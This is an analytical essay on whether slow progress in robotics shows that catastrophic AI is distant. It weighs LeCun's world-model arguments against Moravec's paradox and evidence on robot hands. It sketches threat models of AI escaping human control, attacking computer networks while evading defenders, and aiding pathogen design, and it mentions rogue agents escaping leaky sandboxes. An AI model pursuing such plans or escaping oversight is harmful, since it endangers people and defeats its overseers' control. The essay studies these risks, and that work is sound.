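# Is progress in robotics a good guide to when AI could become catastrophic?

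## What does it mean to time AI danger by robotics?

A ten-year-old can learn in one go to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. Some skeptics about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that because no machine learns the job that way, AI cannot threaten humanity any time soon. The example comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in an interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. Columbia University's engineering school reported a talk in which he made the same point about driving, which a 17-year-old learns in about 20 hours of practice. Both examples concern what current AI is missing, and it takes a further step to infer from them when a catastrophe could happen.

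Timing AI danger by robotics means using the pace of progress in robotics to judge how near catastrophic AI is. Whether this works depends on how progress in robotics is connected to AI's ability to cause a catastrophe. There are at least three possible connections, and telling them apart requires a few definitions.

### Embodiment, world models and AGI

Embodiment means having a body with sensors and actuators (cameras, motors, grippers, wheels) through which a system learns and acts. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes embodied AI as combining the body of a classical robot with the reasoning and partial autonomy of a chatbot or virtual assistant. Existing systems deliver packages, patrol public spaces and help care for the elderly. When skeptics talk about robots, they mean this general-purpose sort. For decades factories have used classical robot arms, which lack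 autonomy and the ability to reason, and few people see those as a sign of approaching danger.

A world model is an internal model that predicts what follows from an action. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey that has not yet gone through peer review, describe it as a function: give it the current state of an environment and an action, and it returns the next state. In symbols, the model estimates

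$$p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_t),$$

the probability of state $z_t$ given the previous state $z_{t-1}$ and the action $a_t$. Someone carrying a stack of plates relies on such a model. They know without trying it that pulling out the bottom plate will bring down the rest.

World models vary in how much they can do. In the scheme of Chu and colleagues, the most basic kind predicts a single step. A stronger kind links steps into a simulation good enough to base decisions on. Such a simulation must stay coherent over many steps, change sensibly when the planned action changes, and obey the rules of its domain. With the strongest kind, the system revises its own model when the predictions keep failing. A claim that some AI "has no world model" could therefore mean that it cannot predict the next step, or only that its predictions become incoherent after fifty steps.

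The word "world" is ambiguous too. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes three worlds that a model might capture, and Chu and colleagues use the same three plus a scientific one, whose mechanisms only experiments reveal:

- The physical world runs on gravity, friction and contact. A bad model of it lets objects pass through each other.
- The digital world consists of websites, operating systems, code and software tools. A bad model of it predicts the result of a command that does not exist.
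- The social world consists of people's beliefs, goals and norms. A bad model of it has someone break a promise and suffer no consequence.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses "world model" more narrowly, reserving it for models of the physical world. *AI and World Models* (2026) observes that the usual descriptions stress physical prediction, but argues that a world model meant to veto an AI's harmful outputs would also have to predict the social world. The difference matters here because an AI could lack a world model of kitchens but have one of computer networks.

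Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at or above human level across most tasks. Definitions differ on whether those tasks include physical ones, so a system that could do every desk job but could not fix a tap would count as AGI under only some of them.

### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" covers at least three outcomes, and arguments about robots often slide between them.

One kind of catastrophe is mass casualties, in which a great many people die but humanity recovers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the Black Death as a historical case, putting the deaths at some 200 million, which it equates to four billion today. Its leading example of how AI might contribute to mass casualties is a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI's help.

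Another kind of catastrophe is lasting loss of human control. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), describes scenarios where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), instead described scenarios with no clear path to regaining control. Both definitions exclude a system that escapes its restrictions for an afternoon before engineers switch it off. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader, covering any risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

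The remaining outcome is extinction, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as the most obvious example of an existential catastrophe, meaning one from which humanity could not recover. They also include permanent dystopia, so a permanent loss of control could be existential even if billions of people survived. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction and might instead leave humanity marginalized.

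These three outcomes differ in kind. A terrorist group could kill millions with an AI that obeys it perfectly, and an AI could escape all control without killing anyone. The outcomes may also require different amounts of physical work, done by different people or machines. So a claim like "AI cannot cause a catastrophe without robots" is incomplete unless it specifies which catastrophe.

### What makes a milestone a good clock

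Economists have worked on a similar problem since at least the 1930s in trying to predict recessions. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, reproduce the criteria for an ideal indicator that Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns drew up in 1938. It would turn ahead of the economy by "an invariable interval", preferably six months, and have a record of half a century or longer. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, says that later scoring systems also counted how many of the economy's turns an indicator had matched, and marked it down for extra movements that matched none, since these can give false signals.

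A milestone is a good guide to when a one-off danger will occur if there is no way to reach the danger without passing the milestone first, and if the interval between them is fairly steady.

Apple blossom meets all of these conditions as a clock for apples. It opens months before the harvest, by an interval that a grower who knows the variety can predict fairly well, and no apple forms without it. If a tree has yet to flower, the grower can be sure of having no fresh apples from it next week. Swallows also arrive before the apples, at much the same time each spring, and their arrival might have predicted past harvests almost as well as blossom. But the tree would still fruit in a year when the swallows stayed away, and a grower who was waiting for them would miss the harvest.

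The skeptic's use of robotics is like that of the grower looking at a tree without flowers: the milestone has not happened, so the danger is not close. It helps to write out what this inference needs. Let $M$ be the date of the milestone, $D$ the date at which the danger arrives, and $L$ the shortest possible gap between them. If nothing can skip the milestone, then

$$D \geq M + L.$$

If the milestone is still at least $k$ years away, the danger is at least $k + L$ years away. Both $k$ and $L$ can provide reassurance, but each needs separate support. A large $L$ would leave time to react even after a sudden breakthrough in robotics. If $L$ is close to zero, the reassurance depends entirely on $k$, which is a forecast about robotics and can be wrong. If AI can become dangerous without reaching the milestone, the inequality does not hold and the state of robotics sets no lower limit on $D$.

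The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed clocks of this kind for AI in a 2020 article, which a critic reprinted with comments in *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*. Etzioni called them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas, and his examples included human-level driving and an AI doctor able to do a doctor's whole job. He rejected the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because passing it would show that human-level AI had already arrived, and so would not come before the event. He and his critic disagreed largely about $L$. Etzioni expected "ample time" for precautions after a canary fell. His critic denied this, and agreed that an AI doctor would be a telling sign but thought that human-level AI would not be far away by the time one existed.

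Economists can test an indicator against past recessions. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no record to show how far ahead progress in robotics would signal one. But one of Moore and Shiskin's criteria still applies. They considered it indispensable, even with good data, that an indicator represent something with a key role in the process. Anyone who uses robotics to time AI danger therefore needs to explain why a catastrophe could not happen until capable robots exist.

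### Three reasons for using the clock

The three reasons below share the premise that robots able to handle unfamiliar physical tasks about as well as a person can are still years away. The reasons differ in what the limitations of today's robots are taken to show.

On one view, weak robots show that AI lacks the intelligence that danger requires. This is robotics as evidence:

1. An AI system could bring about a catastrophe only if it had general intelligence, including a sound model of how the world responds to action.
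2. A system with that intelligence, given a suitable body, would learn chores and driving about as readily as young people do.
3. No AI system learns them that readily, and none will for years.
4. Therefore no AI system will be able to bring about a catastrophe for years.

In this argument, the robot serves as a kind of test of the AI controlling it, and does no damage itself. If the robot can't load a dishwasher, the skeptic takes the failure as evidence of what the AI doesn't understand. Skeptics usually bring up world models here, because they infer from an AI's poor grasp of the physical world that it also has a poor grasp of whatever a catastrophe would require.

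Robotics as means leaves intelligence out of it. The AI may be as clever as anyone likes, but it needs hands:

1. The catastrophe takes a great deal of physical work, either to bring it about or to keep the AI running once people no longer do so.
2. Neither people nor the machines already in service would do enough of that work for the AI.
3. So the AI would need capable robots in large numbers.
4. Robots of that kind, in those numbers, are years away.
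5. Therefore the catastrophe is years away.

The clause about keeping the AI running matters most for extinction, because power stations and chip factories currently depend on human workers. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Someone who fears only mass casualties from a terrorist attack doesn't need the clause, and would have to base the argument only on the work needed to carry out the attack.

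Robotics as definition is the shortest of the three, and people can rely on it without noticing:

1. AI becomes catastrophically dangerous only when it reaches AGI.
2. AGI, by definition, includes physical skill at human level.
3. AI will not have that skill for years.
4. Therefore AI will not be catastrophically dangerous for years.

Readers of AGI forecasts can time AI danger by robotics without realizing it. If a survey's definition of AGI includes physical work, respondents may give a later date for its arrival, and a reader may then take that as the date when AI becomes dangerous.

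Each of these arguments can fail while another holds. If an AI could plan a military campaign better than any general and break into any computer network, but could not learn to load a dishwasher, it would refute the claim that general intelligence brings physical skill with it. The argument that treats robotics as evidence would then fail, but the argument that treats robotics as means would still hold, because this AI could not repair a power line.

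Or imagine that an AI designs a pathogen and hired laboratory staff carry out the physical steps without knowing what they are making. Robotics as means then fails as a guide to when AI could cause mass casualties, because people did the work that the argument says requires robots. The rest of the case for robotics as evidence is unaffected. A skeptic could still hold that no AI will be intelligent enough for such a plot until it can also learn what a child learns, and that the imagined case is therefore distant.

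If researchers agreed to count only cognitive tasks towards AGI, the argument from definition would lose its premise about physical skill, even if the machines themselves hadn't changed. The other two arguments don't involve AGI, so they would be unaffected. The argument from definition is less independent of them, because anyone making it has to explain why danger would come only with AGI. The natural explanations, that only a general intelligence is dangerous or that only a system that can do physical work is, come from the other two arguments. But there are other explanations. For example, one might think that governments and companies will hand over control only to machines that can replace every kind of worker.

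Because the arguments are separate, the same news from robotics can count heavily against one and hardly at all against another. Perlo and colleagues reported in 2025 that embodied systems had unpacked groceries with little prior context, and that developers were slow to match the new models with hardware good enough to use them. A defender of robotics as evidence has to address the grocery result, because a single machine that learns chores easily would be enough to show that the intelligence exists. A defender of robotics as means can accept that result and point to the hardware, because one competent robot in a laboratory is not enough to keep a power station running.

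## Which skeptics tie danger to robots and world models, and why?

Yann LeCun is the best-known advocate of treating robotics as evidence of how close AI is to becoming dangerous. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for breakthroughs in deep learning. He left Meta in late 2025 after twelve years and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), investors put $1.03 billion into it at a valuation of $3.5 billion. The company is founded on LeCun's view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. Developers train these models to predict the next word of a text. LeCun is a leading expert in the field, but he also has a financial stake in being right.

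The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also expect slower progress than most AI companies do. They rely on different evidence, though, and someone can expect slow progress without concluding that the risk is low.

### LeCun's case, from the house cat to Sciences Po

Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes a February 2024 interview in which LeCun compared the size of language models with that of a cat's brain. He said the brain has 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections, and treated these as the counterpart of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. By this measure the largest models had reached the size of a cat's brain, but LeCun still rated the cat as smarter and thought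 the models lacked something other than size.

In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI called for work on controlling AI much smarter than people. LeCun replied on X that people would first need "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reproduces the post in a long extract from an October 2024 *Wall Street Journal* interview. LeCun thought it premature to work urgently on controls for a machine that nobody had begun to design. He did not say when such a machine might exist.

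In the same interview, LeCun made his most quoted remark, that fears about AI are "complete B.S." In the passage that Mind Matters reprints, the interviewer had asked whether to be afraid that AIs would "soon grow so powerful that they pose a hazard to us". Slashdot's summary leaves out "soon" and has LeCun dismissing worries about AI threatening humanity in general. But he also told the interviewer that AI as capable as a person could easily take decades, so his remark was at least partly about timing. To explain his view, he again compared AI with a cat, which has a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning. He found none of these in the leading AI systems, including Meta's. When such systems seemed to reason, he said, they were "merely regurgitating" what they had absorbed in training.

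At Columbia University the same month, LeCun contrasted models' success on the bar exam with their failure at simple jobs that a child can do (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. LeCun knew that some cars already drove themselves, but said that they relied on approaches that "cheat". He said the main risk was control of AI by a handful of companies.

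Language models improved a great deal over the next two years, and LeCun conceded part of this. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him telling *Wired* that the models were "becoming really good at generating code", but he added that this would not lead to human-level intelligence at all. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, he said that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year". In July, at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he argued that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

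Yann LeCun spoke at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, days after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slowing the race to build the most advanced models. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that language models are very limited and are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, and paraphrases the rest of his argument. He thinks only an AI above human level could bring about the dangers Amodei described. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, but not within three years, and considers it unrealistic in the short term that such an AI would orchestrate mass cyberattacks or bioterrorism.

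This last claim connects LeCun's view of language models to a view about danger. If it is false, AI could still cause a catastrophe soon, even if everything he says about cats and children is true. Two weeks later he went further. Forlini (2026) is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for recent incidents with rogue AI agents.

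LeCun's dates are less reassuring than his tone suggests. If superhuman AI is at least three years away, and only superhuman AI is dangerous, then a catastrophe is at least three years away. In 2024 he said superhuman AI could easily take decades, which is a weaker claim than saying it will take at least that long.

### The argument at full strength

A comparison with a house cat is easy to mock, since plenty of things that can kill people are less intelligent than cats. The reasoning behind it is better. LeCun explains much of it in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* about AI and science. Combined with his remarks elsewhere, it supports an argument along these lines:

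1. An AI pursuing a harmful goal against human opposition would meet situations it had never met before, and would have to plan its way through them.
2. To plan, it would have to predict the consequences of its actions, which takes a world model.
3. Text contains too little information about the world for an AI to learn such a model from it.
4. Robots reveal whether an AI has such a model, because a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen cannot get by on memorised answers.
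5. Robots still fail in unfamiliar kitchens, so today's AI could not carry out a harmful plan against opposition.

The premise about opposition is plausible for loss of control and extinction. When people notice an attack, they change passwords, disconnect machines and arrest accomplices. An AI following a memorised recipe would be stuck as soon as they did something the recipe didn't cover. The premise is much weaker for mass casualties, because a terrorist group that uses AI for technical advice can do the planning itself.

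LeCun describes planning as a search. The planner specifies the state of the world it wants and looks for a sequence of actions that would produce it. With $f$ as its world model, the planner chooses actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ to make

$$C(z_T), \quad \text{where } z_t = f(z_{t-1}, a_t),$$

as small as possible. Here $z_T$ is the predicted final state and $C$ measures how far it is from the goal. People do this when they think through a new situation before acting, and it lets them handle problems that nobody trained them for.

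The search relies on $f$ at every step, so small errors build up. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a fifty-step plan right only about 8% of the time. LeCun's remedy is to predict less detail over longer periods, as the ideal gas law does when it predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. He proposes AI systems with several levels, where the lower ones make detailed short-term predictions and the higher ones make rough long-term ones.

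He says a pure language model does no search, because it only produces one word after another. But he grants that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he calls a very primitive form of search. This criticism is weaker than saying AI cannot plan at all, and a primitive method can improve.

LeCun supports the premise about text by contrasting words with video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. Much of a video also can't be predicted from earlier frames, so a system that tries to predict every detail fails. In InformatiqueNews' *AMI Labs mise sur les World Models*, he describes language as a low-dimensional, serialised version of our thoughts, and the real world as continuous and noisy. The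 article gives the example of an eighteen-month-old, who understands gravity and cause and effect long before mastering language.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It learns a simplified representation of what it observes, leaving out details it can't predict, and makes its predictions within that representation. In October 2026 he and Randall Balestriero published a study comparing how well different models represent the world. They claim that a small model does this better than a language model 660 times larger, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*. LeCun has an interest in the result, so replication by other groups would make it more convincing. Even if it holds up, a model that represents physical scenes poorly can still be good at predicting what a computer program will do.

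The premise about robots addresses a real problem with written tests. A model's training text may contain thousands of questions like the ones in an exam, which makes it hard to tell memory from understanding. LeCun says that companies fill the gaps by having experts write more answers, but there are infinitely many possible questions. When a question falls outside what the experts covered, a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid". Kitchens constantly present new variations, such as a drawer that sticks or a knife left under the plates. If a robot coped with all this, it would be hard to attribute its success to memory.

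LeCun's remark that self-driving cars cheat complicates this argument. He means that they can drive without the understanding that lets a teenager learn in 20 hours. If so, engineers can sometimes give a machine a difficult skill without the general ability that people use for the same task. They might produce harmful skills that way too, and the argument would then fail even if LeCun is right about what today's AI doesn't understand.

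### Brooks on hands, Mitchell on common sense

Rodney Brooks bases his skepticism about robots on the field's history. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he writes that AI researchers have been trying to get robots to handle objects for more than 65 years. Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks at MIT by 1961. In the mid-1960s engineers developed a gripper with two parallel fingers that open and close, and it is still the most common robot hand. Many groups have built hands with jointed fingers, but none is strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and none has shown much dexterity beyond a particular task.

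Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope to solve this by training robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks objects that videos leave out touch. He also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the limits of another method, in which people steer robots through a task hundreds of times to generate training data. According to Holson, the operators get no feedback about force at the robot's wrists, can do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and feel nothing through its hands. He guesses that the resulting precision is one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding towels, but probably not for some of the challenges he has proposed for humanoid robots, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

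Brooks calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoid robots to take on people's manual jobs within decades. Scientific American quotes his forecast that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the gap "a few-years-away problem". Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it bothers making them when humanoids will soon take over.

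This forecast is about robot hands, and it mostly supports the case for robotics as means. Brooks's views on danger rest on two other claims, neither of which depends on how well robots can grip things. In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) wrote that AGI was much further away than many pundits claimed. He also ridiculed the idea of a machine that subverts human society in pursuit of a goal people gave it, arguing that a program clever enough to do that would understand the problems it was causing. Even if it would, people often understand the harm they do and carry on, so he would also need a reason to think that the program would stop.

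Brooks also argued in the 2017 essay that AI was far from improving itself, because no program could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Nine years later, even LeCun describes language models as really good at writing code. Brooks might reply that writing code is different from understanding it, since he warns in the same essay against inferring competence from performance. Even so, AI has improved enormously at code since 2017, while he still sees no general dexterity in robot hands. Someone who judged AI's overall progress by robot hands would have missed most of it.

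Brooks says language models surprised him and most other people in a similar way. Researchers had long expected that a machine would need experience of the real world to handle language well, but language models turned out to be "self-contained language machines" with no such experience. Their success counts against assuming that an ability requires a body just because people acquire it with one, though it doesn't show that every ability can be acquired without one.

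Melanie Mitchell bases her argument on common sense, the everyday background knowledge that people rarely put into words. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she lists self-driving cars and housekeeping robots among long-promised technologies that proved much harder to develop than experts expected. She blames overconfident forecasts on several fallacies, such as treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Her conclusion is about how hard it is to build humanlike AI, so inferring from it that the risk is low requires assuming that only humanlike AI is dangerous.

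LeCun adds this premise, if Alliancy's paraphrase is accurate. Brooks comes close to it in a remark quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), where he says the worry comes from confusing real advances in one aspect of AI with the enormously harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". That may be a fair reply to someone who fears that an AI will develop a will of its own, but it doesn't address the danger from terrorists, who already have a will and may only want technical help from an AI.

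Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who think the risks are serious, also dispute the inference that safety work is premature because the danger is distant. Their example of this view is the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared such work to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. LeCun's post about the house cat makes much the same point. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how long safety mechanisms will take to develop. If they take longer than the dangerous AI itself, waiting for the AI's design means starting too late. That is a reason to start early even if LeCun's dates are right.

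### Does danger need the same world model as housework?

LeCun's evidence about text concerns the physical world (gravity, objects, video). The conclusion about harmful plans concerns the setting in which a plan is carried out, which may consist largely of computer networks and people. The conclusion follows only with an unstated premise, that the world model an AI needs to be dangerous is the same one it needs for housework, or at least that it could not acquire one without the other.

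Much of what LeCun says about science counts against this premise. He points out that one could in principle describe a conversation using quantum field theory, but nobody would, because psychology works at a more useful level. A good representation leaves out whatever doesn't help with prediction. Someone planning to break into a company's network needs to predict how its servers will respond and what its staff will notice. A model that predicted these things well could leave out how plates behave when stacked, just as the ideal gas law leaves out the individual molecules.

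LeCun also denies that human intelligence is general. He calls it very specialised and points out that a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess. If skill at one task implies so little about skill at another, an AI could be worse than a cat at moving around a room and better than any person at finding flaws in software. The more specialised intelligence is, the less we can infer about an AI's other abilities from its failures in the kitchen.

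Even the obstacles LeCun identifies are smaller in the digital world. Code consists of a limited set of symbols, so an AI working with it doesn't have to predict endlessly varied images. It can also check its own work. LeCun says that a person has to judge whether an answer was good for most tasks, but that if the outputs are programs or mathematical proofs, "you can run and check them". A system that types a command and reads the result has observed a state, an action and the next state, and it can do this millions of times without physical damage. His theory therefore gives reasons to expect AI to get good at code well before household chores.

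A defender of the premise could reply that AI lacks more than knowledge of physical objects. LeCun's list of what cats have and AI lacks includes memory, reasoning and planning, which are useful for almost any task. If AI fails at chores because it cannot plan or adapt to surprises, it should also fail at a long campaign against human opponents. Deceiving people is also more like doing chores than writing code, because an AI can't retry the same deception on the same suspicious guard a thousand times. Some harmful plans also depend on physical processes. A new pathogen, for example, has to spread between real bodies, however good the AI is with computers.

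This is the best defence of the hidden premise, but it makes robots a poor test of the missing abilities. Researchers can test planning, memory and adaptation directly by giving an AI a long, unfamiliar computer task or having it negotiate with people who are trying to thwart it. A robot adds causes of failure that have nothing to do with intelligence. If it drops a glass, the AI may have planned badly, or it may have planned well but the robot's fingers couldn't detect the glass slipping. Brooks's evidence about touch suggests that bad hands will be a common cause of such failures for years.

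Someone could also develop the kind of world model LeCun wants and run it in a data centre years before anyone builds a robot hand good enough to clear a table. If such a model is what makes AI dangerous, the danger could arrive while robots are still clumsy. LeCun is trying to speed up the development of such a model, and Alliancy's reporter ends by remarking that his world models seem to be the ones to worry about. LeCun expects people to direct AI systems, even ones cleverer than they are, as they would a staff of research assistants: "we will still be their boss". But slow progress in robotics does not support his prediction that people will stay in control.

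## Do clumsy robots show that AI lacks dangerous intelligence?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes it in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. The paradox makes it harder to treat robotics as evidence about intelligence. If machines can acquire abstract skills decades before physical ones, an AI that fails at housework might still be able to plan an attack on a computer network.

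Narayanan gives the example of a chess-playing robot, for which working out a move that will beat a grandmaster is easy compared with physically moving the piece. Someone who judged the robot only by how its arm moves would badly underestimate how well it plays chess.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He thought the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement hold a billion years of experience in surviving. We are so good at seeing and moving that we don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he believed it feels hard only because we haven't mastered it yet.

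This explanation partly supports both sides. If reasoning is a recent and fairly simple addition, engineers could reproduce it long before they reproduce a hand. But Moravec also called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and said that it works only because much older knowledge of the physical world supports it. If that is true of machines too, an AI without this knowledge would reason badly in unfamiliar situations. Yann LeCun could accept this half of the explanation and still treat a robot's clumsiness as a sign of weakness in the AI controlling it.

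Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a task's difficulty for people "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Skeptics who infer from clumsy robots that AI lacks dangerous intelligence assume that different skills arrive in machines at about the same time because they go together in people. A weak correlation is enough to undermine that inference, so the case against using robotics as a guide doesn't depend on the stronger form of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines.

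### Narayanan's objection to the paradox

According to Narayanan, nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate each one for difficulty to people and to machines, and plot the results. The trouble is in choosing the sample. He sorts tasks into four groups, with examples like these:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
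| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers mostly pay attention to tasks like soccer and web search. Soccer interests them because people show that the skill is possible but machines don't have it yet, and web search because it makes people much more productive. Programmers solve thousands of problems like tic-tac-toe without anyone noticing, and few serious researchers spend their careers trying to predict hit songs.

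Suppose there were 100 tasks in each group. A task's difficulty for people would then be unrelated to its difficulty for machines. But if you left out the tasks that were easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task would fit the paradox, purely because of which tasks you chose. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, similarly attributes the paradox to the examples that come most readily to mind.

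According to the same post, Moravec probably meant something different from what people now mean by the paradox. He claimed that reasoning needs little computing power, while perception and movement need a great deal. That claim has held up poorly, because the AI systems that are best at abstract work today run in enormous data centres.

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s used logical rules to work out how to stack blocks. Such programs turned out to work only in narrow domains with complete rules, and to fail on messy real problems. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which believers in the paradox usually say is hard for machines. Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the foundations that animals developed over hundreds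 of millions of years.

He thinks the paradox has misled people in both directions. Some expect superhuman scientists and chief executives soon, because they take reasoning to be the easy part. Others assume they needn't worry about robots, because robotics is hard and will improve slowly. His counterexample is computer vision, which people also cited as a hard problem until its performance shot up around 2012. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but nobody ran them on graphics processors until around the time of the breakthrough. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough tomorrow.

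His argument about the choice of tasks seems right, so no one should cite the paradox as a law. But it doesn't make robotics a good guide to when AI could become catastrophic. If we can't predict how hard a task is for machines from how hard it is for humans, then a machine's failure with dishes is no guide to whether it will succeed with computer networks. His example of computer vision further weakens the skeptic's case, because it undermines the forecast that robots will stay clumsy for years.

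His speculation about foundations is more useful to the skeptic, because it implies that AI without common sense about the world will also be poor at open-ended reasoning. But Narayanan offers another explanation for the limits of AI reasoning that has nothing to do with bodies. On this account, the important factor is whether a machine can easily check the work. AI can get very good at chess by playing millions of games and learning at once who won each one, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which ones were good.

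The distinction fits the past year's record better than Moravec's. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, that Anthropic's model Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is a commentator's report, so it calls for some caution. But the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so it is the kind of abstract work where we would expect rapid progress if Narayanan's explanation is right. AI does much worse at abstract work that nobody can check automatically, such as judging which research idea is worth pursuing.

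### Why robots lag

What we can infer about intelligence from a clumsy robot depends on why the robot is clumsy. LeCun attributes the clumsiness to the AI's lack of a good model of the physical world. There are at least four other explanations, with different implications.

Robots may be clumsy partly because training data is scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a similar record of what their hands felt as they washed dishes. Rodney Brooks makes a related complaint that videos leave out touch. Practice is also slower and more expensive for a robot than for an AI writing code. If scarce data is the main cause, AI could be far more capable in any field where records are plentiful or practice is cheap.

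But if this explanation is right, LeCun is partly right too. A teenager can learn to drive without a vast stock of driving data, so an AI that needs one is a less efficient learner. This inefficiency would matter most in unprecedented situations, such as when people discover a harmful plan and improvise a defence. How much it would matter depends on how new the situation is. An AI may never have faced a particular network administrator who is changing all the passwords, but it has read thousands of accounts of administrators doing that.

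Robots may also be clumsy because of their hands. One way to check is to have a person control the robot, as companies do when they generate training data. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson doubted that a robot controlled this way would be precise enough to hang up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. The person has all the intelligence and common sense the task requires, so if the robot still can't hang up the shirt, we can learn very little about an AI from the robot's failure under its control.

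Reliability and repair costs explain why robots are missing from homes even when they can do a job in a laboratory. Suppose a robot handles each plate safely 99% of the time. The chance that it clears 20 plates without breaking any is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

so it would break something at nearly one dinner in five. Its owner would also have to pay for worn motors and damaged fingers. Few people would buy such a robot, however well its AI understood plates. An attacker who can try a break-in over and over, without anyone noticing the failures, could succeed with a much less reliable machine. When a single failure would give the attacker away, reliability matters for the attack as well.

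The explanation closest to LeCun's is that the control software is weak. If a person can fold a towel by steering a robot, and the AI can't do it with the same robot, the software must be at fault. But the software may be failing at something specific to movement, such as the fast corrections that keep a grip steady, rather than at planning or understanding.

The same split between planning and execution occurs on computers, where robot hardware plays no part. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) quotes the developers of OSWorld, a test in which AI agents operate ordinary desktop software by looking at the screen. They examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had written a detailed, accurate plan. METR cautions that clicking may not explain everything, because agents also did poorly on a web test that gave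 them the structure of each page as text.

Poor hands, repair costs, scarce data and weak software probably all contribute to the lag in robotics, along with whatever AI fails to understand about physical objects. But poor hands and repair costs are almost no evidence of how intelligent AI is. Scarce data and weak software are some evidence, but only of how AI learns and how well it controls movement. To conclude that an AI could not carry out a dangerous plan, the skeptic needs evidence that the same weaknesses spoil its plans outside robotics.

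### Software and robots side by side

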